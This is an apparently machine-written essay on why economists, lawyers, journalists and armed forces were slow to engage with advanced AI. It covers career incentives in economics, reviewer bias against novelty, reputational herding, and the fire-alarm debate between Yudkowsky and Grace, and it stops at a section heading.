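# Why established professions were slow to take advanced AI seriously, and whether economists and armed forces change that

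## The claim, and what counts as taking AI seriously

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or surpasses people at most cognitive work. People who expect it soon have long complained that the professions with the most influence over public decisions ignore it: economics, law, journalism, politics and the officer corps. Governments rely on these professions to tell them which dangers are real, so if the professions are wrong about AI, public policy will probably be wrong too. The other possibility is that they are right, and a small technical community has let its enthusiasm distort its forecasts.

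Two narrower terms come up often. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks a person can, though writers draw the line in different places. Transformative AI, the economists' term, is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A machine might pass every test for AGI and still change little for years because firms are slow to reorganise around it, so an economist can doubt that AI will be transformative without doubting that AGI is coming.

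### The question and its answers

On 2 October 2022 Franziska Fischer, a computer science student, posted a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. The post, *Why does AGI occur almost nowhere, not even just as a remark*, was about the models economists and political analysts use for forecasting. Many people in that community expected AGI within two or three decades, and they argued over whether the world economy would double in years, weeks or days afterwards. Governments were setting climate targets for 2050 and analysts were projecting China's economy thirty years ahead, but hardly any of them mentioned AGI. Fischer thought that even a 20% chance of AGI within three decades should make it the largest factor in any medium-term argument about economics or politics.

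*EA and LW Forums Weekly Summary (24–30th Oct 22)* (2022), a digest of posts on the EA Forum and the related site LessWrong, included a complaint about GiveWell, which ranks charities by what they achieve per dollar. GiveWell discounted future benefits by 4% a year, and 1.4 percentage points of that stood for the chance that some major event would radically change the world. The complainant thought this far too low given current AI forecasts. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2040, and the median date in a survey of experts by the group AI Impacts was 2059. At a constant yearly chance, Cotra's figure works out at about 3.8% a year and the survey's at about 1.9%, so both put the chance from AI alone above GiveWell's 1.4% for all major events. But Fischer's own 20% in thirty years works out at about 0.7% a year, only half of GiveWell's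 figure. A forecaster who accepted that chance in 2022 could have included AGI in a general margin for surprises without mentioning it, so its absence from a published forecast is weak evidence of what the forecaster believes.

Fischer offered three guesses: people in these fields did not know how fast AI was moving, they planned for slow progress because planning for fast progress is useless, or the debate existed and Fischer had missed it. Fischer found none convincing, and also wondered whether people who work on AI overrate their own field.

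One reply turned that last suspicion around, arguing that established institutions are just as likely to overrate theirs. It said the traditional elite fields (the examples were the press, actors, lawyers and autocrats) do not teach AI and so cannot steer its development. Their members advance by showing confidence and winning their peers' approval, and admitting that AGI matters would hurt both, "because if it's important, then none of them are important". The reply predicted that economists would speak up, since they have the background in decision theory to understand what superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at nearly everything) would mean and can see what is happening in industry. It expected the same of the military, which sometimes recognises and responds to emerging dangers. After that, the rest of the elite might have to face it.

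The claim combines an explanation, that people in established fields deny AI's importance to protect their own, with a prediction, that economists and armed forces will break the pattern and pull the others along. The two are in some tension, because economists and officers also have standing to protect. If protecting it keeps lawyers and journalists quiet, a better grasp of decision theory should not be enough to make an economist speak up, since on this account ignorance was never the obstacle. Either the pressure to deny is weak enough for good evidence to overcome, in which case it also explains less about the lawyers, or economists and officers stand to gain something from advanced AI that lawyers do not. The writer did not choose between these possibilities.

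Other people who replied to Fischer needed no hidden motive:

- Economics has become an empirical discipline, and nobody can measure the effect of a treatment that has not yet occurred.
- No body with worldwide authority produces or checks AI forecasts, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
- Few economists work on AI, and economics journals may favour established topics and clever methods over important questions.
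- AGI is a minority concern even among academic computer scientists, so nobody should expect outsiders to worry about it more than they do.
- AGI is fictional until somebody builds it, much like power from nuclear fusion, and there is no reason for everyone to organise their thinking around a fictional technology.

A psychologist who had worked in an economics department for four years agreed with the point about journals and went further. The psychologist argued that academic economists care above all about publishing clever theorems and quantitative results in a handful of journals. They therefore reject ideas that challenge the field's core assumptions, such as the assumption that growth rates change smoothly, because those ideas endanger their next paper and their path to tenure. Another commenter called this a reductive caricature that outsiders often draw. The psychologist conceded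 that some subfields of economics challenge the standard models, but returned to the original question of why economists, automation and unemployment aside, treat most of the economy as likely to carry on much as it is.

Neither of them settled the question, but their exchange separates two explanations that people tend to treat as one. A young economist who avoids AGI because no leading journal will print the paper is responding to a career incentive. That economist may privately think AGI is enormously important and need not feel threatened by it. The reply about elite fields holds only if acknowledging AGI would lower the person's own importance.

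People still make the comparison with fiction. The essay *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, on the site of Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for global affairs, uses the phrase "speculative science fiction" for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario with two endings in 2030. In one, safety rules slow development and AGI turns out well, and in the other, the United States and China keep racing.

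In 2022 the person who drew the fusion comparison could fairly add that fusion was at least making progress. That remark no longer holds, because AI has advanced quickly since. METR rates AI systems by how long the tasks they can do would take a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at three and a half minutes. By May 2026, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put a system from Anthropic at the 16-hour mark, beyond which METR considers its own tests unreliable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) set March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. Many forecasters expect slower progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert put AGI, under a demanding definition, at 2050 if it comes this century at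 all. A profession that needs ten years to change its mind has enough time if the forecasters are right, but not if OpenAI meets its target.

### Five steps of engagement

People who argue about whether economists or generals "take AI seriously" often have different thresholds in mind. For example, one person may think a speech is enough, while another expects a budget. It helps to split engagement into steps, using a finance ministry as an example.

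1. Mentioning a risk. The ministry's thirty-year budget outlook contains a sentence warning that AI could shrink the tax base.
2. Studying it. A ministry economist models what happens to income tax receipts if machines do most paid work.
3. Taking a collective position. The ministry adopts a written view on how large the danger is. For a whole profession the equivalent is a joint statement, such as the one economists issued in July 2026.
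4. Committing money and staff. The ministry opens a permanent office with its own budget, and hires people whose careers depend on the subject.
5. Acting to reduce the danger. On the ministry's advice, the government bars companies from training larger models until outsiders have tested the current ones for loss of control, which means a system that people can no longer correct or switch off.

Institutions do not always take these steps in order. A government can open an office first and leave the thinking to it. Some cases also fall between steps. The Pentagon's committee on AGI counts as study if its members only write reports, but as something more if they can redirect funding.

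People can engage with the question of advanced AI without agreeing with those who are worried about it. An economist who builds a careful model of transformative AI and concludes that growth will rise by half a percentage point has engaged with it. Calling AI hype in a lunch conversation does not count as engagement. If only alarmed people counted as serious, the claim about elite professions would be true by definition, since every sceptic would be classed as in denial.

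Taking the first four steps does not make anyone safer either, because only the last step requires anyone to lower the risk. An army might study AGI, declare it decisive for the next war and spend billions to get it before a rival does. That army would be treating AI as very important, but it might also be adding to the danger. The prediction that the military will "speak up" does not specify whether the military would try to reduce the risk, because a general who warns that the enemy must not get AGI first has also spoken up.

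Adoption, the use of AI as a tool, is different from all five steps. A ministry could buy a chatbot for every clerk and reach 100% staff use without anyone asking what happens if later systems resist correction, or if the clerks' jobs disappear. A court could ban chatbots from its own offices and still commission a serious study of who is liable when an autonomous system kills someone. The court would be engaging with AI without adopting it. The two are easy to confuse because adoption is much easier to count. Licences, log-ins and survey answers about weekly use are readily available, while records of who has studied loss of control are scattered and thin.

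There is also an intellectual reason why professionals slide from one to the other. A professor of economics, commenting on the LessWrong essay *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, described colleagues who assume, without ever saying so, that AI will always be a normal technology and a tool in people's hands. To someone who thinks this way, the only question left is how quickly firms will adopt the tool. The professor partly blamed the habit of dividing the inputs to production into capital and labour, and proposed dividing them instead into physical work and information processing, whether people or machines do them. If the professor is right, part of the silence comes from the categories economists learned as students rather than from pride.

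### What would confirm or refute the claim

The explanation is about motives, which are hard to test because anyone can invent a self-interested reason for someone else's opinion. It therefore needs evidence that people's behaviour follows the incentive. Economists may play AI down to protect their standing, and AI researchers may talk it up to increase theirs, but neither possibility is evidence about when AGI will arrive.

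Such evidence would include professionals expressing much more concern in anonymous surveys than in print, which would mean that something is discouraging them from speaking. If people who raise the subject early lose publications, promotions or invitations, those penalties would explain the silence. Tenured and retired people should also be less dismissive and speak more freely than those still looking for a post. Ordinary caution about one's career would produce the same pattern, so none of this would show that a profession is defending its own importance. To show that, dismissal should be strongest among the people whose expertise AI most directly replaces, and weaker among those whom it leaves alone or makes more useful.

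The explanation would be weaker if anonymous answers matched public ones, if careers did not suffer, or if sceptics gave reasons and changed their minds when the systems improved. It would also be weaker if professionals whose jobs were at risk openly treated AI as a serious threat. *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, an essay on the website of Peter Turchin, who studies why societies become unstable, predicts that reaction. AI now threatens workers with advanced degrees, who have the skills and connections to organise. On this view, a surplus of educated youth was the main force behind revolutions from 1848 to the Arab Spring, and lawyers led a disproportionate number of them (Robespierre, Lenin and Castro had all trained in law). If the essay is right, lawyers who feel threatened by AI will fight it in public, which they can hardly do while claiming it is unimportant. A campaign to save legal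 jobs would refute the denial explanation, but it could run for years without addressing loss of control, so it would not show that lawyers had engaged with the largest risks.

The competing explanations imply different times at which professions will start discussing advanced AI. If missing data is the cause, economists should start writing as soon as AI visibly affects wages and output, regardless of the effect on anyone's status. If the journals are the cause, economists should write about AGI in blogs and policy papers well before they do in journals. Professions that follow the views of computer scientists should shift a few years after computer scientists do. People who call AGI fictional should change their minds after a demonstration, even if forecasts did little to persuade them. Several of these explanations could be true at once, in different professions or in the same one.

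The prediction is easier to test because it concerns public acts, but it combines three claims. The first is that economists and armed forces will act before lawyers, journalists and politicians do. The second is that they will act for roughly the reasons given, economists because they understand the stakes and can see what is happening in industry, and armed forces because they are alert to threats. The third is that the other professions will then act because of them. The first claim could be true without the third. If a single event, such as a striking product or a serious accident, alarmed everyone within a few months, economists might act a few weeks before the others without influencing them. Showing influence would require legislators, editors or judges who cite economists or officers as their reason for acting, or professions that saw the same events but stayed quiet until economists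 spoke.

"Speak up" also needs a threshold. One economist's blog post doesn't show that the profession has spoken up, since someone in every large profession has mentioned every large risk. On a fair reading, the profession must take at least a collective position, and it must be about advanced AI itself, because economists were writing about automation and unemployment long before anyone asked Fischer's question. The original reply expressed only the hope that the dam would start to break and gave no date, so the prediction cannot strictly fail. But four years have passed since then, and if AGI might arrive within two more, leadership that begins after it arrives would be of little use.

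## Which research topics a career rewards

The psychologist who answered Fischer in 2022 attributed academic economists' silence on AI to a handful of journals and the path to tenure. This explanation is easier to check than most because economists have studied in detail how their own profession promotes people. If it is right, an economist could expect AI to transform the economy within fifteen years and still reasonably spend the next six years writing about the minimum wage.

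### From an idea to a tenure vote

Tenure is a permanent academic post. In the United States, a new assistant professor usually has six or seven years to earn it and must leave if denied. The candidate submits a list of publications, some unpublished papers and a plan for future research. The department asks senior economists elsewhere for letters comparing the candidate with others in the same field, and then its tenured professors vote. Most of them work in other fields and will not read the papers closely, so they rely on the letters and the names of the journals.

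An economist who writes about an unfamiliar subject can have trouble getting published, well before any tenure vote. An editor has to find two or three referees, and if hardly any economists work on the subject, the referees will come from neighbouring fields. An economist writing about the minimum wage can assume the standard model of the labour market and go straight to the new result. Someone writing about machines that do all paid work has to defend the premises first, and a referee can object to every one of them. No data can settle these objections, because the event has not happened. Even if the paper is published, the people asked to write letters for the tenure case may not know whom to compare the economist with.

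Economists rank five journals above the rest: *Econometrica*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the *American Economic Review*, the *Review of Economic Studies* and the *Journal of Political Economy*. In *Publishing and promotion in economics*, Heckman and Moktan (2018) followed economists whom the top 35 US departments had hired onto the tenure track between 1996 and 2010. Among people with similar amounts of published work, those with three top-five articles received tenure at 4.7 times the rate of those who had published elsewhere. (This is the speed at which people who are still waiting get tenure, so it does not mean that their chance of ever getting it was 4.7 times as high.) Heckman and Moktan later revised the estimate downwards, but the final version of the article (2020) still reports that top-five articles have a powerful influence on tenure decisions.

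Some of that gap could reflect quality, because better papers may end up in better journals. Heckman and Moktan therefore asked junior professors at the top 50 departments to imagine two candidates with the same number of equally good articles, only one of whom had published in the top five. If departments cared only about quality, the top-five candidate would win half the time. Respondents in the top ten departments put that candidate's chance at 89% on average. They may be wrong about their senior colleagues, but people choose topics based on what they believe the committee wants.

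Publication in a top-five economics journal is a rough guide to quality. The median article in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, which is outside the five, drew more citations than the median article in the *Journal of Political Economy* and the *Review of Economic Studies* taken together. Heckman and Moktan argued that trying to publish in the top five pushes young economists towards follow-up work, which is easier for referees to judge and more likely to give clean results. They also found that editors tend to pick papers by people they know, though they conceded that editors' knowledge of those people may improve the selection on balance.

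### Hard methods and soft questions

George Akerlof, a Nobel laureate, made a broader complaint in the same issue of the *Journal of Economic Literature* as Heckman and Moktan's final version. *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (Akerlof 2020) argues that the profession rewards "hard" work, meaning work with the precision of a formal model or a statistical test, and undervalues "soft" work. Economists then neglect important problems that are difficult to approach in a hard way. This can happen without anyone disapproving of those problems, as long as economists notice which papers get people promoted.

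In an earlier talk, *Sins of Omission* (2017), Akerlof described this as a multi-tasking problem, which arises when an employer pays for only one part of a job. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores will drill their pupils for the test and neglect the rest. In the same way, economists who earn promotion with simple models and statistics will look for problems that suit those methods. Akerlof wanted journals and departments to tolerate a much wider range of methods. His argument is plausible, but it rests on an insider's judgment, and he did not estimate how many important topics economics has missed.

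Transformative AI is also an awkward case for Akerlof's argument, because the subject is partly soft and partly hard. There are no data on an economy in which machines do most of the work, but growth theory supplies plenty of equations for one, so an economist can write a model hard enough to satisfy any referee. The softer work is choosing the assumptions behind the equations, such as whether AI systems are tools that people own or agents that earn and spend, and whether property rights would survive a large shift of power. A typical paper settles these choices in half a page. If Akerlof is right, we would expect economists to still write about AI, but mostly by changing one number in a familiar model and leaving the assumptions alone.

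### How reviewers treat novelty

The best experimental evidence comes from medicine. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues worked with an American medical school on a real competition for ideas about hormone-related disease. They collected 150 short proposals and recruited 142 of the school's researchers to judge them. Each judge scored 15 randomly chosen proposals on a scale of 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them, which gave 2,130 scores.

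A librarian indexed every proposal with standard medical keywords, and the team measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. After adjusting for the topic, the author's record and features such as the number of references, the team found that scores fell by about 2.7 points from the least to the most novel proposal. That is a large drop, since the standard deviation of all the scores was 2.6. A little novelty raised the score, however, and the drop came from the most novel proposals.

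Random assignment decided who read which proposal, but nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal and leave everything else about it unchanged. Boudreau and colleagues accept that very novel proposals may be worse bets on average. The novelty estimate also rests on only 689 of the scores, those for proposals from inside the university, where the team had enough information about who wrote them.

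The study had clean experimental evidence that judges were harder on proposals close to their own work. In the estimate that included both distance and novelty, going from the closest judge to the most distant added about 1.5 points, while going from the least to the most novel proposal took away 2.8. Taken literally, these figures imply that the most novel proposal, read by the most distant judge, would lose about 1.3 points. A paper on transformative AI is probably in that position, because so few referees are experts on it. The team also tested whether judges were serving their own interests and found that limited understanding fitted the scores better. So a referee who rejects a strange paper may simply not understand it, although these judges had no reason to fear that a proposal would make their own profession obsolete.

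Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) studied about 1.06 million published research articles from 2001, across all disciplines. They called an article novel if it cited a combination of journals that no earlier article had cited together, and highly novel if it scored in the top 1% of its field. Their VoxEU summary, *Bias against novelty science*, reports that highly novel articles appeared in journals with an impact factor (the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles) 18% lower than comparable conventional articles did. Yet their odds of becoming one of the most-cited 1% of articles in their field were 40% higher. Since only about one article in a hundred reaches that level, most highly novel articles still don't, and an editor who doubts that a particular one will is usually right.

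Two other results in the VoxEU column matter more for tenure. Highly novel articles had a citation advantage only from the fourth year after publication, and moderately novel ones needed at least nine years. An assistant professor who publishes a highly novel paper in the third year of a seven-year contract would therefore see its citations rise at about the time of the tenure vote. The extra citations also came from other fields, while the author's own field did not cite novel work unusually often. An economist's paper on AGI might therefore attract extra citations from computer scientists but not from the economists who vote on tenure.

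By contrast, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, examined peer review at 49 journals in the life and physical sciences and found that more novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted, even when the referees were equally enthusiastic. They also measured novelty by unusual combinations of journals in the references. The two findings can both be true if researchers who expect a leading journal to reject an unusual paper send it to a lesser one instead, since the leading journal's acceptance figures would then not include it.

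All three studies use a narrow measure of novelty, and none is specifically about economics. A paper on transformative AI might cite only standard growth theory and count as conventional, even though its premise would startle most readers. Grant reviewers probably penalize very unfamiliar work, but the evidence for a similar penalty at journals is mixed.

Researchers may also stay out of a field even when no referee has rejected their work. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found that after an eminent life scientist died prematurely, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published markedly more. The outsiders drew on different earlier work, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. They had apparently been reluctant to challenge the leading figure in the field during that person's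 lifetime. Economists might hold back in the same way if the leading names in growth or labour economics regard AI as just another technology, although nobody has done a comparable study of economists.

### A junior economist's choice

Suppose a junior economist has six years until the tenure vote and two ideas for papers. One is an incremental labour paper that applies a known method to new wage data. The other is about what happens to wages if AI can do every job. The numbers in the table are invented and favourable to both ideas. The tenure committee gives ten points for an article in a top-five journal and three for a chapter in a special volume, and each paper gets one chance at publication.

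| Paper (invented figures) | Chance of acceptance | Points if accepted | Years taken | Expected points per year | Chance of a top-five article in six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour paper | 30% | 10 | 2 | 1.50 | 66% |
| AI paper | 10% | 10 | 3 | 0.33 | 19% |
| AI paper with funding | 10% | 10 | 2 | 0.50 | 27% |
| AI paper with a sympathetic editor | 25% | 10 | 3 | 0.83 | 44% |
| AI paper with both | 25% | 10 | 2 | 1.25 | 58% |
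| AI chapter in a special volume | 80% | 3 | 2 | 1.20 | 0% |

The expected points per year are the chance of acceptance times the points, divided by the years. For the labour paper, that is 0.3 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1.5. The last column assumes the economist writes the same kind of paper for all six years, which is enough time for three labour papers. The chance that all three are rejected is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so the chance that at least one is accepted is 66%. *Higher novelty longer handling process* (Information Matters, 2022), which used data on 700,000 publications, gives some support for the AI paper's extra year.

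At first the labour paper brings four and a half times as much career reward per year as the AI paper. Funding that pays for research assistants or frees the economist from teaching saves a year, but it helps little on its own because the AI paper will probably still be rejected. An editor who wants papers on the subject helps more. A chapter in the special volume does nearly as well as a paper with both funding and such an editor, because the chapter is almost certain to be published.

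None of these changes makes the AI paper score higher than the labour paper, so an economist who cares only about tenure never switches. For one who thinks AI is the more important subject, the career loss from writing about it falls from 1.17 points a year to about 0.3. New outlets should therefore mostly attract people who already wanted to write about AI. If a respected volume invited chapters on AI and hardly anyone offered one, the lack of outlets could not have been the main reason economists had written so little about it.

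The last column leads to a different conclusion for young economists. In a department that insists on a top-five article, the chapter doesn't help the case for tenure, so a special volume will appeal mainly to people who already have it. Junior economists need the sympathetic editor. They can still work on AI with less risk to their careers by writing two labour papers and one funded AI paper. That plan also fills six years and gives a 56% chance of a top-five article, only ten percentage points below the safest plan. On these numbers, career pressure is a good reason not to specialise in transformative AI before tenure, but a much weaker reason to avoid the subject entirely.

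### What one economist reports

An economist who works on AGI wrote in an online discussion that publishing on transformative AI is "a nightmare" because reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups and editors play safe. The economist has proposed one such set-up, a growth model without the usual division between capital and labour. Papers that make small changes to the established literature are far easier to publish, the economist wrote, but are likely to be irrelevant or misleading.

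This comment is testimony from one person with an interest in the matter. Researchers seldom blame their own papers for being rejected, and the comment gives no count of submissions or rejections. Still, it describes the same pull towards follow-up work that Heckman and Moktan warned about, and it comes from someone who has had papers rejected. Another participant in the discussion was more hopeful, noting that economists publish odd papers, such as ones on folklore or on why people pray for rain. Perhaps somebody only had to write the first paper on AI that dropped the standard assumptions.

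The two accounts can be reconciled. A paper on praying for rain has an unusual subject, but it can use standard methods, with data and a test that any referee can follow. Economists also enjoy a surprising conclusion when it follows from premises they already accept, but they are less receptive when the premises are strange.

### Tenured scholars, new outlets and people who need neither

If career concerns keep economists away from advanced AI, those with tenure should take it up first. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024), which combined seven large data sets on American academics, found that they moved towards more novel research after tenure and produced fewer highly cited papers, which suggests they were taking bigger risks. More than half added a new line of research, but nearly all continued at least one old one, so tenure seems to widen people's interests more than it redirects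 them. The study followed only people who received tenure, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a secure job from that of age and experience.

Senior economists could be the first to discuss AI even if tenure made no difference, because they get more invitations to speak and write about everything. The evidence that tenure matters would be stronger if individual economists took up the subject soon after promotion, or if untenured economists wrote about it under pseudonyms or in blogs and left it off their publication lists.

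If the career explanation is right, economists should also write more about advanced AI when new outlets open. The 2025 Stanford conference on transformative AI and its volume offer a way to test this. An increase alone would be weak evidence, because editors commission volumes on subjects that already interest people. AI systems were also improving quickly at the time, so economists who had been waiting for evidence would have started writing then too. The career explanation would gain more support if many of the contributions had sat unpublished for years. Climate change, a subject with a much longer history, allows a similar test using counts of papers in the leading journals.

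Whatever those checks show, the explanation covers only a small group. Economists at central banks and finance ministries do not need top-five articles, and neither do retired professors or economists who write newspaper columns. Lawyers, journalists, politicians and officers have careers to protect, but they do not need a referee's approval to mention AGI in a speech. If they also stayed silent, they had another reason, such as fear of standing apart from their colleagues. Some tenured economists may have kept the habits that earned them tenure, but that is a weaker claim than that the journals prevented them from writing about AGI.

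Publishing incentives also do not explain why an economist would dismiss transformative AI. An economist who cannot publish on the subject has a reason to work on something else, but not to tell colleagues over lunch that the idea is nonsense, since a tenure committee will not reward the remark. The reply to Fischer about elite fields tried to explain this kind of denial, but that explanation needs evidence about standing and reputation, which publication data cannot provide.

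## Fear of looking foolish, and silence in groups

Fear of embarrassment might explain why people keep quiet about AGI or laugh it off where journals and tenure cannot. Someone who warns of a danger that never arrives looks gullible, but staying silent about a real danger is less embarrassing because many others usually stayed silent too. Economists, psychologists and sociologists have each developed theories of this behavior, which differ on what the quiet expert privately believes.

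### Being wrong alone

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed how reputational herding can arise, in which managers who worry about their reputations rationally copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. In their model, two managers decide one after the other. Some managers are competent and some are not, and nobody knows which, including the managers themselves. A competent manager receives useful information about the investment, while an incompetent one receives noise that looks just like it. Employers watch both decisions, find out later whether the investment paid off, and revise their opinion of each manager, which is all the managers care about.

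Expert advice can work the same way. Suppose a parliamentary committee asks two economists in turn whether AI will destroy a large share of jobs within ten years. Before they speak, the committee thinks yes and no are equally likely, and gives each economist a 50% chance of being competent. Competent economists are right 80% of the time, and they always agree, because they read the same evidence in the same way. Incompetent economists are right half the time, by luck. (The figures are invented.) The first economist says no, but the second has evidence that points to yes.

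If the committee takes both answers at face value, its opinion of the second economist ten years later will depend on who was right:

| Outcome | Chance that the second economist is competent |
|---|---|
| Both were right | 65% |
| Only the second was right | 53% |
| Both were wrong | 46% |
| Only the second was wrong | 13% |

The last figure comes from Bayes' rule. The second economist is wrong alone in 18.75% of all cases. She is wrong alone despite being competent in 2.5% of all cases, because she must be unlucky while the first economist is incompetent but lucky (0.25 × 0.2 × 0.5). Dividing 2.5 by 18.75 gives 13%. A mistake she makes alone therefore lowers the committee's estimate of the chance that she is competent by 37 percentage points, compared with four if both economists make it. Being right alone raises the estimate by only three points, because competent economists never disagree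 in this example. The committee therefore knows that at least one of the two is incompetent, and she may just have been lucky.

The first economist's answer is as reliable as the second economist's own evidence but points the other way, so the second economist puts the odds at fifty-fifty. If she answers honestly, the committee will rate her at 33% on average. If she says no and the committee believes her, she can expect about 56%. A shrewd committee will realise that anyone in her position would agree with the first economist, so it will learn nothing from her agreement and leave its opinion of her at 50%, which is still better than 33%. She therefore says no, and the committee hears two experts agree even though the evidence was evenly split.

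The pressure to agree exists even if no one finds out the answer. If the committee judged her only on whether she agreed with the first economist, and still assumed she was reporting her real view, it would rate her at 60% for agreeing and 33% for disagreeing. This matters for AGI because both economists may have retired before anyone knows who was right.

Scharfstein and Stein believed that herding requires competent people to make the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this is true only in a special case. Suppose competent economists form their views independently. Whatever the first economist said, the committee will then put the chance that the second is competent at 62% if she turns out right and 29% if she turns out wrong. If the two economists' evidence conflicts, it cancels out, leaving the odds where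 they started. If those odds were fifty-fifty, she has no reason to prefer either answer. But if everyone started out thinking that "no" was 60% likely, she does better by saying "no", even when her own evidence points to "yes". Her rating will then average about 48%, against 42% if she says "yes".

In this version the second economist believes what she says, but her answer can still do harm. A 40% chance of mass unemployment may well justify preparing for it, and a committee that had seen all the evidence would prepare. But an economist whose reputation depends on being right will give the more likely answer, which for most catastrophes is that they will not happen. The model exaggerates the problem by allowing only yes or no. A real economist can say "probably not, but prepare anyway", although a listener who remembers only "probably not" will still learn nothing about the risk.

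Ottaviani and Sørensen also calculated when an expert will dissent. In the example with shared mistakes, an economist who the committee thinks is 50% likely to be competent will dissent only if she has private grounds to put that probability at two-thirds or more. If competent economists err independently, 55% is enough. People who work closely with AI are therefore likely to speak up before lawyers who have read a few articles about it, even if both are equally worried. Some experts with weaker grounds will also contradict the first speaker, because dissent can make them look confident, so an early warning does not prove that the person giving it knew better.

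People can also follow the majority for good reasons. A lawyer who cares only about the truth and sees that most computer scientists are calm about AGI should probably give their opinion more weight than her own hunch. Economists call this statistical herding, and it can look just like reputational herding.

### The smoke-filled room

The herding model describes people who speak in turn to an audience that judges them. But in many professions nobody asks for an opinion on AGI, and people pick up the consensus by watching each other. This can produce pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately doubt the apparent consensus but each thinks the others believe it.

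The usual evidence is an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked people to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, some alone and some in groups of three. After a few minutes, the experimenters released white smoke through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room, according to a psychology textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, according to a Macmillan textbook. Only three of the eight groups of three strangers included someone who reported it. When the other two people in the room were actors who glanced at the smoke and carried on writing, only 10% of participants reported it.

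If being with others made no difference, and each person had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, someone would have reported it in 98% of the groups of three. Someone did in only 38% of them. There were only eight groups, but the gap is too large to be due to chance alone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the experiment to AI in October 2017 in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that people in the smoky room try to look calm while they check how the others are reacting, and the others are doing the same. He pointed out that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, yet people who hesitate over the smoke will leave when they hear an alarm. He inferred that they had hesitated because they feared looking foolish, whatever they told themselves about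 the odds of a fire. An alarm makes it no longer embarrassing to leave, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does too.

Yudkowsky argued that AGI will never have an alarm like this, because every sign of it will be open to dispute. When a computer wins at chess or Go, people can conclude that the game was easier than they had thought. Leading researchers had written that they would believe AGI was close once they could see how to build it, once their own work stopped feeling difficult, or once AI seemed clever in conversation. Yudkowsky thought AGI would have more or less arrived by then. He also argued that people could not rely on experts to sense it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but he oversaw one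 three years later.

These two cases are not a random sample, and Yudkowsky granted that people had also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years. The cases show that an expert's feeling that something is far off is a poor guide to when it will happen, but they are no evidence that AGI is near. His practical conclusion does not depend on AGI being near. People can act without a clear signal or wait for one, and waiting means doing nothing "until it's too late to help much, in the best case", as MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted him.

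### Doubts about the alarm

In *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace (2021) of AI Impacts agreed that embarrassment holds people back but disputed most of the rest. She argued that fire alarms do not reliably end the paralysis. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant sitting among actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, and left quickly when a person in a vest told them to go. Grace thinks alarms work partly by waking people up and partly because an authority has decided in advance that everyone must leave. The authority made that rule long before any fire, when being cautious did not look like panic.

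If she is right, the lack of a natural alarm for AGI matters less, because institutions can build their own. A government could decide now to impose specific precautions once AI systems pass a certain test. An official who later applied the rule would only be following procedure.

Grace also questioned what the smoke experiment shows. The people who failed to report the smoke told the experimenters they had rejected the idea of a fire. They thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested a truth gas that would make them answer the questionnaire honestly. They also said they had paid little attention to the others in the room. If they were right about their own reactions, they were not hiding any fear, which weakens the experiment as an example of pluralistic ignorance. Latané and Darley themselves leaned towards the view that people with calm companions fail to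 recognise the danger. But Grace noted that people may not admit to being embarrassed, even to themselves, and that some of those in the film looked far from relaxed.

An earlier experiment by the same psychologists suggests that embarrassment matters even less. Participants heard someone apparently having a seizure in another room. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went to help before the seizure ended, and the rest went afterwards. Of those who thought four others were also listening, 31% had tried to help by the time it ended. As Grace pointed out, the supposed listeners could not see how the participant reacted, so fear of looking foolish is at best part of the explanation. Participants may have assumed that someone else would deal with it. A judge who leaves AGI to the computer scientists might be assuming the same, even without fearing anyone's opinion.

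The groups may even have been right to stay calm, since the smoke was harmless. Three people who all find something only slightly suspicious have more evidence than one person does, and the people who sat alone may have overreacted. Grace thought this was possible but did not claim to know. She also listed many situations unrelated to fear in which being watched stops people from acting, such as correcting a professor's equation or being the first to dance. In her view, someone who walks out of a room seems to be asking the others to follow, and it hurts if nobody does.

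In Grace's own account, groups respond to danger more gradually. One person jokes about the smell of smoke, another takes the joke half seriously, somebody goes to look, and the group's worry grows or fades. Concern about the ozone layer and early genetic engineering grew in roughly this way, starting with a few worried scientists and without any single alarm. These examples show that societies can respond to ambiguous evidence, but not that they respond fast enough. Grace suspected that people would act together on AI too late.

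Events since then partly support both Yudkowsky and Grace. Experts still disagree by decades about when AGI will come, as Yudkowsky expected. But he also expected that people would fear looking stupid for calling AGI imminent almost until it arrived, and by 2026 AI companies were publicly setting dates for automated researchers. Either AGI is very near or attitudes can shift gradually, as Grace argued.

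### How one person can stop a cascade

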